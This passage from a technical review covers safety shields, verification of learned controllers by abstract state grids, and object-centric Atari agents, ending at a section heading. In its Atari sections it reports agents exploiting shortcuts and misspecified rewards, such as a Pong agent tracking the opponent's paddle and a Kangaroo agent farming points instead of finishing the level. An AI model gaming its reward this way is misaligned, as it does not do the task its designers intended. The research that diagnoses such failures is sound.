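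The 2024 paper also tested whether the change of coordinates affects learning. The shield and the agent can use different coordinates, since a program can convert the state for either. The researchers trained agents with no shield, with a shield computed in the original coordinates, and with a shield computed in the new coordinates. The agents learned in either the original or the new coordinates. The table shows the scores over 1,000 runs.

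| Task and measure | Agent learns in | No shield | Shield in original coordinates | Shield in new coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite: targets reached (higher is better) | Original | 1.123 | 0.786 | 1.499 |
| | New | 0.917 | 0.889 | 1.176 |
| Ball: hits used (lower is better) | Original | 39.897 | 37.607 | 36.593 |
| | New | 39.128 | 40.024 | 39.099 |
| Cart-pole: penalty for drifting away (lower is better) | Original | 0.007 | 0.019 | 0.001 |
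| | New | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The shield in the new coordinates came first or tied for first in every row. For the satellite, this is because the shield is more accurate and so blocks fewer harmless moves.

The results for the agent's own learning are mixed. Agents that learned in the new coordinates did better in five of the nine comparisons. They scored a perfect 0.000 on cart-pole under all three conditions, and did slightly better with the satellite under the original shield and with the unshielded ball. The best satellite and ball scores, however, came from agents that learned in the original coordinates, and Brorholt and colleagues conclude that the transformation did not help. Several of the differences are tiny and the scores are reported without error bars, so the safest reading is that coordinates chosen to suit a shield have no consistent effect on learning.

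Shields can help or hinder learning. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review in Communications of the ACM, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) explain that a shielded agent wastes no time on disasters but may miss experience that would have helped it learn the task. In one demonstration, a drone delivers packages in gusty wind. A shield that allowed a 3 or 5 per cent risk of a crash within 20 steps led to faster learning and higher reward than no shield. A shield that allowed no risk forced the drone to take a long detour around a building and lowered its final reward.

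### From the grid back to the real system

The main theorem of the 2024 paper shows when a shield computed in energy coordinates also works for the original system. Let f be the function that converts an original state s into the new coordinates. In state s, the shield allows the actions assigned to the cell that contains f(s). If the algorithm has found every cell that each action can reach, this rule is a valid shield for the original system, starting from any state whose cell is unmarked.

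The proof follows the steps the algorithm uses to find those cells. The algorithm takes the set of all original states that f maps into a cell, applies the original laws of motion to the whole set, and converts the results into the new coordinates. The actual state s is in that set, so the state that follows s is among the results. An allowed action leads only to unmarked cells, so the next state is also in an unmarked cell, and the same argument applies at every later step.

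The proof doesn't require f to be a good choice, or even to keep all the information in s. Any information f loses only adds to the cases that the algorithm must guard against, so a bad f cannot make an exactly computed shield unsafe. Pairing energy with height produced a grid with no safe cells, which was an obvious failure, whereas the coffee robot's bad abstraction gave it a policy that looked reasonable but failed.

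The condition about finding every reachable cell is harder to meet. For systems that combine smooth motion with sudden jumps, no program can compute the reachable cells exactly in every case. Brorholt and colleagues therefore simulate one step from a few evenly spaced points in each cell and record where they end up. For the random loss of speed at a bounce, they can use the worst value. This method can still miss reachable cells that lie between the sampled results, so the algorithm may leave a cell unmarked that it should have marked. The theorem therefore no longer applies, and the researchers acknowledge that the method cannot provide hard guarantees.

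They tested how much this matters by letting an agent choose at random among the allowed actions, which tests a shield more severely than a sensible policy would. On a grid of 900,000 cells, they found an unsafe run with four sample points per cell, but none in a million runs with 16. A method that covers every possible successor produced a guaranteed shield, but it took 41 hours on the grid that sampling had handled in 19 minutes.

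The 2024 shields also rely on sampling, so the theorem supports the change of coordinates but does not certify the 650-cell shield. Uppaal Coshy gives a still weaker guarantee, because it draws random outcomes, such as the loss of speed at a bounce, from their distribution instead of using the worst value, and it can miss rare ones. Zero failures in 10,000 runs put the chance of failure in a two-minute run below about 1 in 1,900, with 99 per cent confidence. This is strong test evidence, and enough for a ball, but it is a statistical estimate and not a proof, which is easy to overlook in work meant to guarantee safety.

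### When the model is wrong or incomplete

Even an exact computation guarantees only that the modelled ball is safe. In the model, a bounce leaves the ball with at least 72 per cent of its energy, so a ball that lands with an energy of at least 54.3 will rise to four metres again. A worn ball that could lose 20 per cent of its speed instead of 15 would need 61.3. The shield would still use 54.3, and more computation would not reveal the error. Könighofer and colleagues make the same point about perception. A shield can keep a drone out of every state that the model labels as a collision, but it cannot ensure that a vision system recognises the obstacle.

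Simplifying the model carries a similar risk. Users of Uppaal Coshy can leave variables out of the grid, and the tool then fixes them at their starting values. This is harmless for the counter that tracks the player's hits, but Brorholt and colleagues warn that leaving out a variable that affects the motion can make the shield unsound. Users must also decide what happens at the edge of the grid. If they declare speeds above 13 m/s unsafe, the shield forbids hitting a ball that is already moving fast, although the original task allows it.

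Often the agent cannot observe the full state either. A shield must work with the set of all states the agent might be in, and the number of such sets grows exponentially with the number of states. In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) use knowledge of the task's structure to split the problem into parts, such as the four quarters of a maze. They compute a small shield for each part and allow an action only if all the small shields allow it. For a maze with 257 states, this cut the computing time from 6,314 seconds to 1,504. For a maze with 401 states, computing a single shield exceeded the time limit, while computing the divided one took 1,605 seconds. They prove that the combined shield still avoids every unsafe state, provided that the parts cover the whole task and the model contains every transition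 that can happen.

Two groups have recently relaxed the assumption that engineers know the model's probabilities in advance. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) estimate them from data. They found that a shield built on the single best estimate of each probability can violate its safety limit. Their shield instead uses a range around each estimate and assumes the worst value in it. If the ranges contain the true probabilities with 99 per cent confidence, for example, the safety guarantee holds with the same confidence.

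Their shield also keeps track of how much risk the agent has already taken. Many probabilistic shields do not, and Könighofer and colleagues show how this can let an agent exceed its risk limit. Suppose the limit is a 10 per cent chance of disaster over four steps, and one action carries a 10 per cent risk each time. A shield without memory allows that action at every step, because the agent could always take only safe actions afterwards. An agent that takes the risky action four times has a 34 per cent chance of disaster.

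*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) updates the shield while the agent is still learning. Suppose the data so far put the risk of an action somewhere between 10 and 30 per cent, and the limit is 20. A cautious shield blocks the action, but then the agent never collects the data that might show it to be acceptable. An optimistic shield allows the action, though the true risk may be above the limit. As data accumulate, the range narrows and the two shields differ less. Both still depend on people to supply a correct list of the states and the possible transitions between them.

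## Training on abstract states so that a controller can be proved safe

A shield must stay in place as long as the agent runs, because the agent's policy may still be dangerous. If engineers could prove that the policy never leads to an unsafe state, they could deploy it without a shield. But this is hard to prove for a neural network that controls a physical system.

### Why a network over continuous states is hard to verify

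Checking a single decision is easier than checking a policy's behaviour over time. An engineer describes a small region of inputs, such as all sensor readings consistent with an obstacle straight ahead, and a program tries to prove that the network never chooses "forward" in that region. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call this step-wise verification and consider it the most mature part of the field, although the time it takes can grow exponentially with the size of the network. But a policy can pass at every step and still fail later, because small errors add up. Ruling that out requires a proof that covers the network and the physical system together over time.

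A program does this by tracking a whole set of states at once, such as a box, and computing a new box guaranteed to contain every possible next state. The network may choose many different actions within one box, and allowing for all of them makes the next box larger than necessary, which widens the range of actions again. *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (Tian, Zhi and colleagues, 2022) traced this growth in a system with two variables. The margin of error on the network's action was ±0.98 at the third step and ±4.47 at the fourth, while the margin from the physical equations had reached only ±0.46. Boxes this loose can overlap unsafe regions that the system never enters, making the proof fail even for a safe controller.

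### One action per cell

The remedy is to change the network's input before training starts. Engineers divide the state space into a grid of cells, as for the ball's shield, but now they give the network only the boundaries of the current cell. For a car at position 0.19 with velocity 0.01, the input might be the four numbers 0, 0.2, 0 and 0.02. Every state in that cell produces the same input and therefore the same action.

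A program can now treat the network as a lookup table. It reads off the action for each cell and finds every cell that this action could lead to, as the shield algorithm did for all actions. This gives a finite graph. A model checker, a program that examines every path through such a graph, can decide whether any path breaks a given rule. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning on Abstract Domains*, proved that every real transition has a counterpart in the graph, so if no path reaches an unsafe cell, no real run does either. The graph can also contain paths that no real run follows, so an unsafe path in the graph does not prove that the controller is unsafe.

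The size of the cells also affects learning. In the same 2021 experiments, coarse cells barely changed the reward on a pendulum task but lowered it on two other tasks. Finer cells restored the reward but increased the amount of checking needed.

### How *Trainify* splits cells

*Trainify*, a 2022 framework by Jin, Tian and colleagues, uses failed proofs to decide where the grid should be finer. It does this with counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a technique from software verification. The network trains on coarse cells, and the model checker tests the required properties. If a property fails, the checker returns the cells where it fails, the program splits those cells, and training resumes on the finer grid.

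Suppose a controller must keep the water level in a tank between 0 and 4 metres, and at each step it either adds or removes 1.5 metres of water. The grid starts with three cells: 0 to 1, 1 to 3 and 3 to 4 metres. In the middle cell, neither action is safe. Adding water leads to a level between 2.5 and 4.5 metres, and removing it leads to one between −0.5 and 1.5. Every single level in the cell has a safe action, but the network cannot tell 1.2 metres from 2.8. The checker finds the way out of the tank, the program splits the middle cell at 2 metres, and the network can now learn this policy:

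| Cell (metres) | Action | Possible levels one step later (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Add | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| 1 to 2 | Add | 2.5 to 3.5 |
| 2 to 3 | Remove | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 3 to 4 | Remove | 1.5 to 2.5 |

All four ranges lie inside the tank, so checking them is enough to prove that the level stays within bounds from any of the infinitely many possible starting levels, however long the controller runs.

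A failed check doesn't always mean that the controller is unsafe. Suppose the tank always starts at 0.5 metres and the network adds water throughout the original middle cell. The level rises to 2 metres, then alternates between 3.5 and 2 forever. The checker still reports a failure because it has to allow for a level of 2.9 metres in the middle cell. *Trainify* splits the cell without testing whether the counterexample is real, which adds rounds of training but cannot invalidate a later proof.

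The program keeps the grid small by splitting cells only along the variables that appear in the property. Halving a cell along all n variables would produce 2ⁿ new cells. But the policy may need a finer distinction in some other variable, such as a car's speed when the property concerns only its position.

### Six control tasks

The researchers tested the framework on six standard problems. In Mountain Car, a car in a valley must build up momentum to reach a hilltop. In Pendulum, the controller must keep a pendulum upright, and CartPole is the cart-pole problem from the previous section. B1 and B2 are small non-linear systems that must reach a target region, and Tora is a cart on a spring with a rotating arm inside. Where the table gives two rewards, they are for a smaller and a larger network. Higher rewards are better.

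| Task | What the checker proved | Reward, trained on cells | Reward, ordinary training | Checking time per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Reaches the hilltop; is fast enough on the way up | −112, −110 | −116, −111 | 6–29 s |
| Pendulum | Stays within 90 degrees of upright | −131 | −133 | 1 s |
| CartPole | Cart and pole stay within limits for a fixed number of steps | 500 | 500 | 3,266 s |
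| B1 | Reaches the target; stays in the safe region | −120, −117 | −120, −118 | 4–89 s |
| B2 | Reaches the target; stays in the safe region until then | −29, −27 | −26, −24 | 1–2 s |
| Tora | Stays in the safe region for a fixed number of steps | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 1,132–1,242 s |

Rewards were similar throughout, whether or not the controllers were trained on cells. Training on cells did make them less sensitive to moderate noise, since a slightly wrong reading often falls in the same cell as the true state.

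The researchers also tried to verify the ordinary networks with Verisig 2.0, a tool that bounds a network's outputs. It proved eight of 16 cases, left two undecided and did not support the properties in the other six, so the gap partly reflects which properties Verisig can handle. However, simulations found violations in three of the eight unproved cases. Network size had a clearer effect on verification time. Widening the Mountain Car network from 16 to 200 neurons per layer increased Verisig's time from 46 to 3,709 seconds, but increased the time to check the cell-based controller only from 27 to 29 seconds.

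*Trainify* reports times but not the number of abstract states. *Learning on Abstract Domains* gives these numbers for fixed, fine grids. The checker visited about 1,100 cells for Pendulum and 1.3 million for Mountain Car. Allowing for a disturbance of 0.0001 in the car's position at each step tripled the Mountain Car count to 3.9 million. For CartPole and a platoon of four cars, the checker hit a limit of 10 million cells after about four and six hours respectively. It had found no violation by then, but the cells it had not reached could still contain one.

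*Trainify* did less well in a later test. Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, reran it on the six tasks as a baseline for their own method, with partly different properties. Its controllers passed on Pendulum, B1 and B2 but failed on Mountain Car, CartPole and Tora. On Pendulum their average reward was −329, compared with −143 for ordinary training. The researchers had an interest in the outcome, but their explanation that splitting cells does nothing to discourage unsafe actions is plausible. In the tank, the split makes a safe policy possible, but the network still has to learn to remove water in the upper half.

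### Repairing the policy after a failed proof

Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, also use controllers with one action per cell, but they correct them directly instead of retraining them. When a proof fails, their program works backwards to find an earlier cell where a different action would have kept the system safe, and overwrites the action there. It searches earlier cells because a car, for example, may already be going too fast to stop several steps before it crashes.

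In a cruise-control task, the program repaired all five controllers and proved that they would never hit the car ahead, however long they ran. This took 19 seconds on average when the program was given only a definition of a collision and full braking as the sole replacement action. In another task, Car2D, 1,000 simulated runs of the original controller showed no unsafe behaviour, but the proof failed at the third step. Changing 39 cells was enough to complete the proof. Kresse and colleagues could not tell whether those cells had contained rare real failures or only false alarms.

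*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) replaces the neural network with a decision tree. Each question in the tree compares one state variable with a threshold, so the tree itself divides the state space into box-shaped cells with one action each. The verifier follows boxes of states forward from the starting states and splits them wherever they cross a threshold. If a box leaves the safe region, the program traces it back several steps, and half of the next training episodes begin from the region it finds. Training can also move the thresholds, so the cells change with the policy.

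The researchers tried to prove safety for 200 steps. On CartPole, the mean number of proved steps rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, but no run reached 200, and the verifier ran out of memory in 40 of 48 runs. The mean return fell from 496 to 423. On a version of Mountain Car with continuous actions, none of the 12 original trees could be verified. After at most five rounds, 53 of 60 runs ended with a proof that the car reaches the hilltop within 200 steps from every permitted starting position, and the mean return rose from 84 to 92.

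A control group used the same loop but trained only from ordinary starting states. It reached at least 85.2 steps on CartPole and a full proof in 46 of 60 Mountain Car runs. Most of the improvement therefore came from repeatedly training a policy and keeping only versions that verified at least as well. The counterexamples mainly made this faster. On CartPole, two rounds with them achieved as much as ten rounds without them.

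VESPA also shows why good test scores are weak evidence of safety. König and colleagues examined six CartPole policies with nearly perfect returns, including three trees distilled from neural networks, and could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps. One of the six failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states. A test of 1,000 runs would have about one chance in 8,000 of finding a failure in that policy.

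### Proofs from equations and proofs from recorded runs

All these proofs depend on the accuracy of the equations of motion, as the ball's shield does, but they differ in rigour. *Trainify* finds the edges of each box with a general-purpose numerical optimiser, which can miss the true extreme of a non-linear function. VESPA uses interval arithmetic and rounds every bound outwards, so rounding errors cannot invalidate a proof.

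The equations are often unknown, so Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025) build the graph from recorded runs in *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*. Their program groups similar states under readable descriptions, such as "near the start" or "very close to risk area". It draws an arrow wherever a recorded run moved from one group to another, and estimates the arrow's probability from how often this happened. Storm, a model checker for probabilistic systems, then looks for paths that break the safety rule, and a person can read any path it returns.

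A graph like this can omit things that happen. Suppose the tank's pump surges on average once in a thousand steps and adds 3 metres instead of 1.5, which makes the tank overflow from any level above 1 metre. A record of 200 steps has an 82 per cent chance of containing no surge. If it contains none, the graph will have no arrow leading to an overflow, and the model checker will correctly prove that the graph is safe. If the equations included the surge, the box of possible next levels would contain the level it produces, however rare the surge was.

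A recorded graph may also misrepresent the policy. The action assigned to an abstract state matched the policy in 83 per cent of abstract states in a navigation task, 51 per cent in a maze and 37 per cent in a simulated insulin-dosing task. In *Trainify*, the action assigned to a cell is the network's action by construction.

Le and colleagues therefore do not treat a check that finds no violations as proof of safety. Their program then searches for missed failures by starting new runs from states that look risky and steering them towards situations that the recordings cover poorly. Storm found between 5 and 11 violations per task. With a budget of 100 runs, the search found 94 in the maze and 86 in the navigation task. After the researchers added a run-time filter, Storm found none in either task, but the search still found 63 in the maze and 57 in the navigation task. The search records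 a violation whenever a learned risk estimate crosses a threshold, so its totals depend on that estimate.

The paper's theorem limits the chance of missing a violation to δ, but it assumes that every unsafe run either appears in the graph or starts in a state marked as high-risk, and that the program detects unfamiliar situations except with probability δ. Recorded runs cannot establish either assumption. The researchers regard a violation found by Storm as certain, but this is also doubtful, because a path through the graph can join pieces of different runs that the policy would never produce in sequence.

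### How large a system can be

With 100 intervals per variable, two variables give 10,000 cells, four give 100 million and seven give 100 trillion. This growth could limit the method to toy problems, so the table shows the most demanding system in each paper.

| Work | Most demanding system | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, 2021 | Platoon of four cars, seven variables | No proof; stopped at 10 million cells |
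| Jin and colleagues, *Trainify* | CartPole, four variables | Proof for a fixed number of steps |
| Kresse and colleagues | Docking task with over 330 million cells | Proof for all three controllers until docking |
| König and colleagues | CartPole, four variables | Proof for at least 93 of 200 steps on average |
| Le and colleagues | Simulated insulin dosing over 24 hours | Search for failures; no proof of safety |

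Verification is easier than the total number of cells suggests, because a verifier visits only the cells that the controller can reach from its starting states. This let Kresse and colleagues handle the docking task, where the least safe controller needed changes in only 3,309 cells. The difficulty therefore also depends on the size of the starting region. The CartPole proofs in VESPA cover a starting region 10,000 times as large as the one in the 2021 experiments, so step counts and cell counts from different papers are hard to compare.

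The objection still largely holds for proofs. Marzari and colleagues call scalability the main bottleneck in verifying behaviour over many steps, and Kresse and colleagues name higher-dimensional systems as their most important remaining challenge. Learning from coarse inputs has scaled further. Kresse and colleagues report that controllers of the type they repair can match ordinary neural networks on Humanoid, a simulated walking robot with many joints, but they prove safety only for cruise control, docking and a simple car.

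## Objects and relations in Atari Pong

A frame of the Atari game Pong has 33,600 pixels, far too many variables to divide into cells. But only three objects move: the agent's paddle on the right, the opponent's paddle on the left, and the ball. The paddles slide up and down, and a player scores when the other side misses the ball. Twelve numbers are enough to give the current and previous positions of all three objects.

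*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) introduces agents that play from such lists. The agents are called Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents, or SCoBots, because each stage passes only human-named quantities to the next.

### From a frame to a decision tree

Suppose a frame shows the objects at these positions, in pixels from the left edge and from the top:

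| Object | Position now | Position one step earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's paddle | (140, 100) | (140, 100) |
| Ball | (90, 120) | (86, 117) |
| Opponent's paddle | (16, 118) | (16, 115) |

The first stage turns the frame into this list, along with each object's type, size, colour and orientation. The second stage applies fixed functions, such as distance and velocity, to the objects. Here the ball is 20 pixels below the agent's paddle and the opponent's paddle is 18 pixels below it. The ball is moving 4 pixels to the right and 3 pixels down per step. People choose these functions and can add or remove them.

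In the third stage, a small neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units uses these numbers to choose an action. It learns by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, while the first two stages stay fixed.

Even a network this small is hard to read, so the last stage copies its behaviour into a decision tree (distillation). The researchers used VIPER, an algorithm published by Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama in 2018. It first fits a tree to examples of the network's choices. The tree then plays the game, the network supplies the action it would have taken in each state the tree reaches, and the algorithm fits a new tree to all the examples so far. The tree has to play because its mistakes lead to states that the network would rarely visit. VIPER also gives more weight to states where a wrong action has worse consequences.

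The relations matter more to the tree than to the network. Each step in a tree tests a single number, so one test of the vertical distance to the ball decides whether to move down. If the tree has only the two heights, it must test whether the ball is below 110 and the paddle above 110, then repeat this for many other heights, because the boundary between "up" and "down" is diagonal in those two variables. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations, the tree-based agents did worse in six of nine games. The network-based agents did clearly worse in only one, since a network can learn to subtract one height from the other.

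### The opponent's paddle as a shortcut

When the researchers read the tree for Pong, they found that it chose actions based on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This works because the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball up and down with a small delay, so the paddle and the ball are at almost the same height. In 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between their heights was 99.6 per cent.

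In the frame above, an agent that moves towards the ball's height and an agent that moves towards the opponent's height both go down. The two rules agree so often that the reward barely favours the first. The second rule is a shortcut, meaning that it relies on a cue, here the opponent's height, that predicts the right action in training but has no lasting connection with the task.

To test this, Delfosse and colleagues changed the game. In one version the opponent plays as usual but is invisible, and in another it stops moving once it has returned the ball. If it stops at height 60 while the ball heads for height 150, an agent that follows the opponent goes to 60 and misses, while one that follows the ball goes to 150. After training on the ordinary game, both the SCoBots and agents that learned directly from pixels fell to about the level of random play when the opponent was hidden.

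Importance maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, had revealed no problem with the pixel agents. The maps highlighted both paddles and the ball, as one would expect from a competent player. But they don't show how the network uses those parts, so a policy that tracks the ball and one that tracks the opponent can produce similar maps. The tree was more informative because it showed the relation and the threshold behind each action. It suggested that the agent would fail without the opponent, but the researchers needed the changed game to confirm this.

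The object list did not prevent the shortcut. It contained the ball's exact position, and the agent still learned to follow the paddle.

### Repairing the input and repairing the reward

To fix the problem, the researchers deleted the opponent from the object list and trained a new agent without it. The new agent scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 before, and could play when the opponent was hidden. This state abstraction discards information that can matter, since the best shot can depend on the opponent's position, but the agent still learned steep shots that the opponent finds hard to catch.

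An extra reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball also prevented agents from relying on the opponent, and it made early learning easier. An agent playing at random hits a winning shot about once in 2,230 steps, and with the bonus this improved to about once in 820.

In Kangaroo, the problem was the reward. The player is a mother kangaroo who should climb to the top floor to rescue her joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, so agents stayed there to punch them. A better description of the screen cannot correct this, because staying at the bottom does earn more reward. Delfosse and colleagues added rewards for moving up and for moving left or right, depending on the floor. The agent then completed the level every time. The object list made these rewards easy to write, but whoever wrote them had to know the route.

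Extra rewards can also create new faults. In Skiing, where the player must pass between pairs of flags, the agent first received a reward for being close to the flags, and it learned to stop between them. With an added reward for speed, it averaged −6,530 points. The human score is −4,336, and the pixel agents averaged −23,004, which is worse than random play.

### Scores and the object extractor

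The full comparison covered nine Atari games. Delfosse and colleagues trained each kind of agent for 20 million frames, three times per game with different random seeds. A Pong score is the agent's points minus its opponent's at the end of a game, from −21 to 21. The SCoBots averaged 17.5 and the pixel agents 16.4, both above the human score of 14.6.

The researchers conclude that SCoBots did at least as well as pixel agents in every game, but the scores only partly support this. In Boxing, SCoBots with human guidance scored 69 and the pixel agents 90, although SCoBots without guidance scored 97. The pixel agents were also unusually weak in some games. In Kangaroo they scored 790, whereas the same algorithm reached 13,297, more than three times the best SCoBot score, on an older version of the game with its customary settings. The study therefore shows that an agent can play well from a short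 list of objects, but it is weak evidence that agents play better from the list than from pixels.

The list itself was also nearly perfect. The researchers used OCAtari, a program that reads object positions from the game's memory instead of detecting objects in the image. To imitate a real detector, they made the program miss 5 per cent of objects and added random errors to each position, with a standard deviation of 3 pixels in each direction. Network-based agents still learned comparable policies in every game except Kangaroo. This suggests that they can tolerate random errors, but a real detector may miss the same small object every time, which the test does not cover.

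Some games also contain important things that are not objects in this sense, such as the maze walls in Ms. Pac-Man, which determine where the player can go. The researchers acknowledge that their lists do not describe these walls.

### Easier games that trained agents fail

A year later, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, looked for similar failures across many games. They built HackAtari, a collection of more than 200 variations made by overwriting values in a game's memory while it runs. Most of the variations make the game easier or change only its colours. When an agent fails on an easier version, added difficulty can't explain the failure, so the agent probably never learned the task as people understand it.

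One variation of Kangaroo removes the monkeys and the coconuts they throw, so the player can walk safely to the joey. A pixel agent trained with PPO scored 13,525 in the ordinary game and 0 in the safe one. A variation of Boxing colours the player red, and the same type of agent's score fell from 99 to −1.

To check that the changes were simplifications, the researchers recruited about 130 people through an online platform. Each person practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes, then played a variation for another 15. Scores were higher on the variation in 13 games, and much higher in 11 of them. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where it changes the maze.

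Most of the trained agents got much worse on the same variations. The comparison somewhat favours people, since they could keep learning during their 15 minutes with the variation and the agents could not. The researchers also picked variations on which most agents did badly and on which they expected people to do well. The study is therefore strong evidence that such failures exist in many games, but it does not estimate how often an arbitrary change would cause one.

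The object-based agents included SCoBots and agents that see an image with the background blacked out. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, the 2025 paper that proposed this masking, presents it as a lighter way to supply object knowledge, because the agent can keep an ordinary image network. Colour changes had little effect on the object-based agents. The SCoBots had the smallest overall drop of any agent, 20 per cent, and lost less than 30 per cent in nine of the 15 games. But all the object-based agents did much worse on most variations that changed the gameplay.

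IMPALA, a pixel agent with no object knowledge, a larger network and a different training algorithm, also stayed above the level of expert humans on average across the variations. In Pong with the opponent that stops, its score fell from 9 to 6, while the PPO agent's fell from 18 to −15. Despite its high average, IMPALA lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games in the human study, and all of it in the safe version of Kangaroo. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the training algorithm explains IMPALA's strength, but its network also differed, and the study did not separate the two effects. They still regard object knowledge as the more promising route to agents that act for the right reasons. Their results support the narrower claim that object lists protect against changes in appearance but help only somewhat when the game behaves differently.

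### Positions relative to the player

An object list can make learning harder if it gives objects' positions on the screen. In the game Asterix, the player moves between rows and collects items such as cauldrons. The player should make the same move in every row when a cauldron is five pixels to the right, but the screen coordinates differ each time, so the agent has to learn the move again for each row.

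Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, replaced these absolute positions with relative ones. They choose one object as the anchor, usually the player, and subtract its position and velocity from those of every object:

(pᵢ, vᵢ) → (pᵢ − p_anchor, vᵢ − v_anchor)

If the whole scene shifts by b, then (pᵢ + b) − (p_anchor + b) = pᵢ − p_anchor, so the agent receives the same input and its policy stays the same. This holds for every shift and needs no training examples. The agent can still compute the distance between any two objects from the difference between their relative positions.

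The researchers trained agents on 13 Atari games for 40 million frames, with five seeds each. They scored the agents on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human level, and averaged the middle half of the results. An agent using a transformer, a network that can relate every item in a list to every other, scored 0.54 with absolute positions and 1.10 with relative ones. A simpler network improved from 0.62 to 0.77. The pixel agent scored 0.69, higher than both agents given perfect absolute positions, even though it had to find the objects itself. Switching to relative positions raised the transformer's score in Asterix from about 10,800 to 213,500 but lowered its score in Pong from 18 to 13.

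When the researchers shifted the picture on the screen, the pixel agent lost 88 per cent of its score and the agents with absolute positions lost about half. The agents with relative positions lost 5 per cent or less, a drop the researchers attribute to randomness in the games. On ten HackAtari variations, relative positions cut the transformer's drop in score from 30 to 4 per cent. The pixel agent lost only 7 per cent on these variations, far less than pixel agents had lost in the 2025 study, although the two studies used different variations and measures.

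Pong gave the most unexpected result. The table combines scores from the two studies.

| Study | Agent | Change to the opponent | Ordinary game | Changed game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blüml and colleagues | Pixels, DQN (an older standard algorithm) | Stops | 19 | −15 |
| | Pixels, PPO | Stops | 18 | −15 |
| | Pixels, IMPALA | Stops | 9 | 6 |
| Derstroff and colleagues | Pixels, PPO | Hidden | 17 | 17 |
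| | Absolute positions, simple network | Hidden | 18 | −19 |
| | Absolute positions, transformer | Hidden | 18 | −20 |
| | Relative positions, simple network | Hidden | 18 | 18 |
| | Relative positions, transformer | Hidden | 13 | 14 |

In 2024, hiding the opponent had reduced pixel agents to random play, but it made no difference to them in Derstroff and colleagues' experiments. So learning Pong from pixels does not inevitably produce the shortcut, and whether an agent picks it up may depend on details of training. The new result does not show that the pixel agent ignores the opponent, because an agent that uses both the opponent's paddle and the ball might manage with the ball alone. Stopping the opponent is a harder test, since the paddle stays visible but becomes a misleading cue, but Derstroff and colleagues did not run it.

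Relative positions do not reliably prevent the shortcut. The original SCoBots already had the vertical distances from their own paddle to the ball and to the opponent, but they relied on the distance to the opponent.

Relative positions also don't supply information that the list lacks. When the researchers changed the maze in Ms. Pac-Man, the score of the transformer with relative positions fell from 2,449 to 214, and the pixel agent's fell from 3,907 to 466. A person still has to choose the anchor. In a simple game of tag, the agent made about 22 catches per episode with itself as the anchor and 21 with its target as the anchor. With an irrelevant moving object as the anchor, it made fewer than one, compared with 1.8 when it used absolute positions.

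### World models that find their own objects

All the Atari object lists came from the game's memory. Outside games, no such record exists, so a system has to find the objects itself. A common approach is to train a network to describe each image with a few vectors, called slots, that compete to account for different parts of it. Ideally, each slot describes one object. A world model can then predict how the slots will change after an action.

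*Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026) tested whether cleaner slots lead to better plans. In the main task, a disc must push a T-shaped block into a target position. The planner tries sequences of pushes in the world model and picks the one whose predicted slots come closest to those of the goal. The researchers took versions of one slot encoder from different points in its training and built a world model on each. Planning success rose with slot quality, with a correlation of about 0.95, and levelled off once the slots separated the objects well. Later versions of the encoder may also have improved in other ways, so better object separation may not have caused all of the gain.

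Nazirjonov and colleagues then changed the objects' colours. The slot model kept the highest success rate, but DINO-WM, a world model without object representations, did nearly as well. Both use image features from large networks pretrained on a wide range of pictures. A third model, which had learned its image features only from the task's own data, did far worse. They conclude that the pretrained features are an important source of the robustness. If they had compared the slot model only with the third model, the robustness would have seemed to come from representing objects. When they changed the shape of the disc or the block, every model failed, because a new shape alters what happens when the two touch.

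Contact also caused problems in an earlier study. In *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning*, Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues (2025) built a world model that describes each object by its position, depth, size, transparency and appearance. On a task in which a simulated robot arm lifts a cube, it reconstructed images and made predictions about as well as DreamerV3, an established world model that does not separate objects. But policies trained on its object descriptions earned less reward. They learned to reach for the cube and then struggled to grasp and lift it.

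The researchers examined 39 contacts between the arm and an object. The object's description began to change up to ten frames before contact, when the arm was close but had not yet moved anything. Ferraro and colleagues hypothesise that a policy that reads the cube's position from this description gets worse information just when it needs precision. They did not test whether correcting the drift improved grasping, and they trained each policy with only two seeds. The problem may also be specific to their encoder, since the slots used by Nazirjonov and colleagues in a similar cube task represented the arm and the cube separately even during a grasp.

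The two studies also show why good-looking predictions are weak evidence for a good policy. Success at lifting depends on a few frames around the fingertips, which have little effect on image quality averaged over the whole picture.

### When a list of objects helps most

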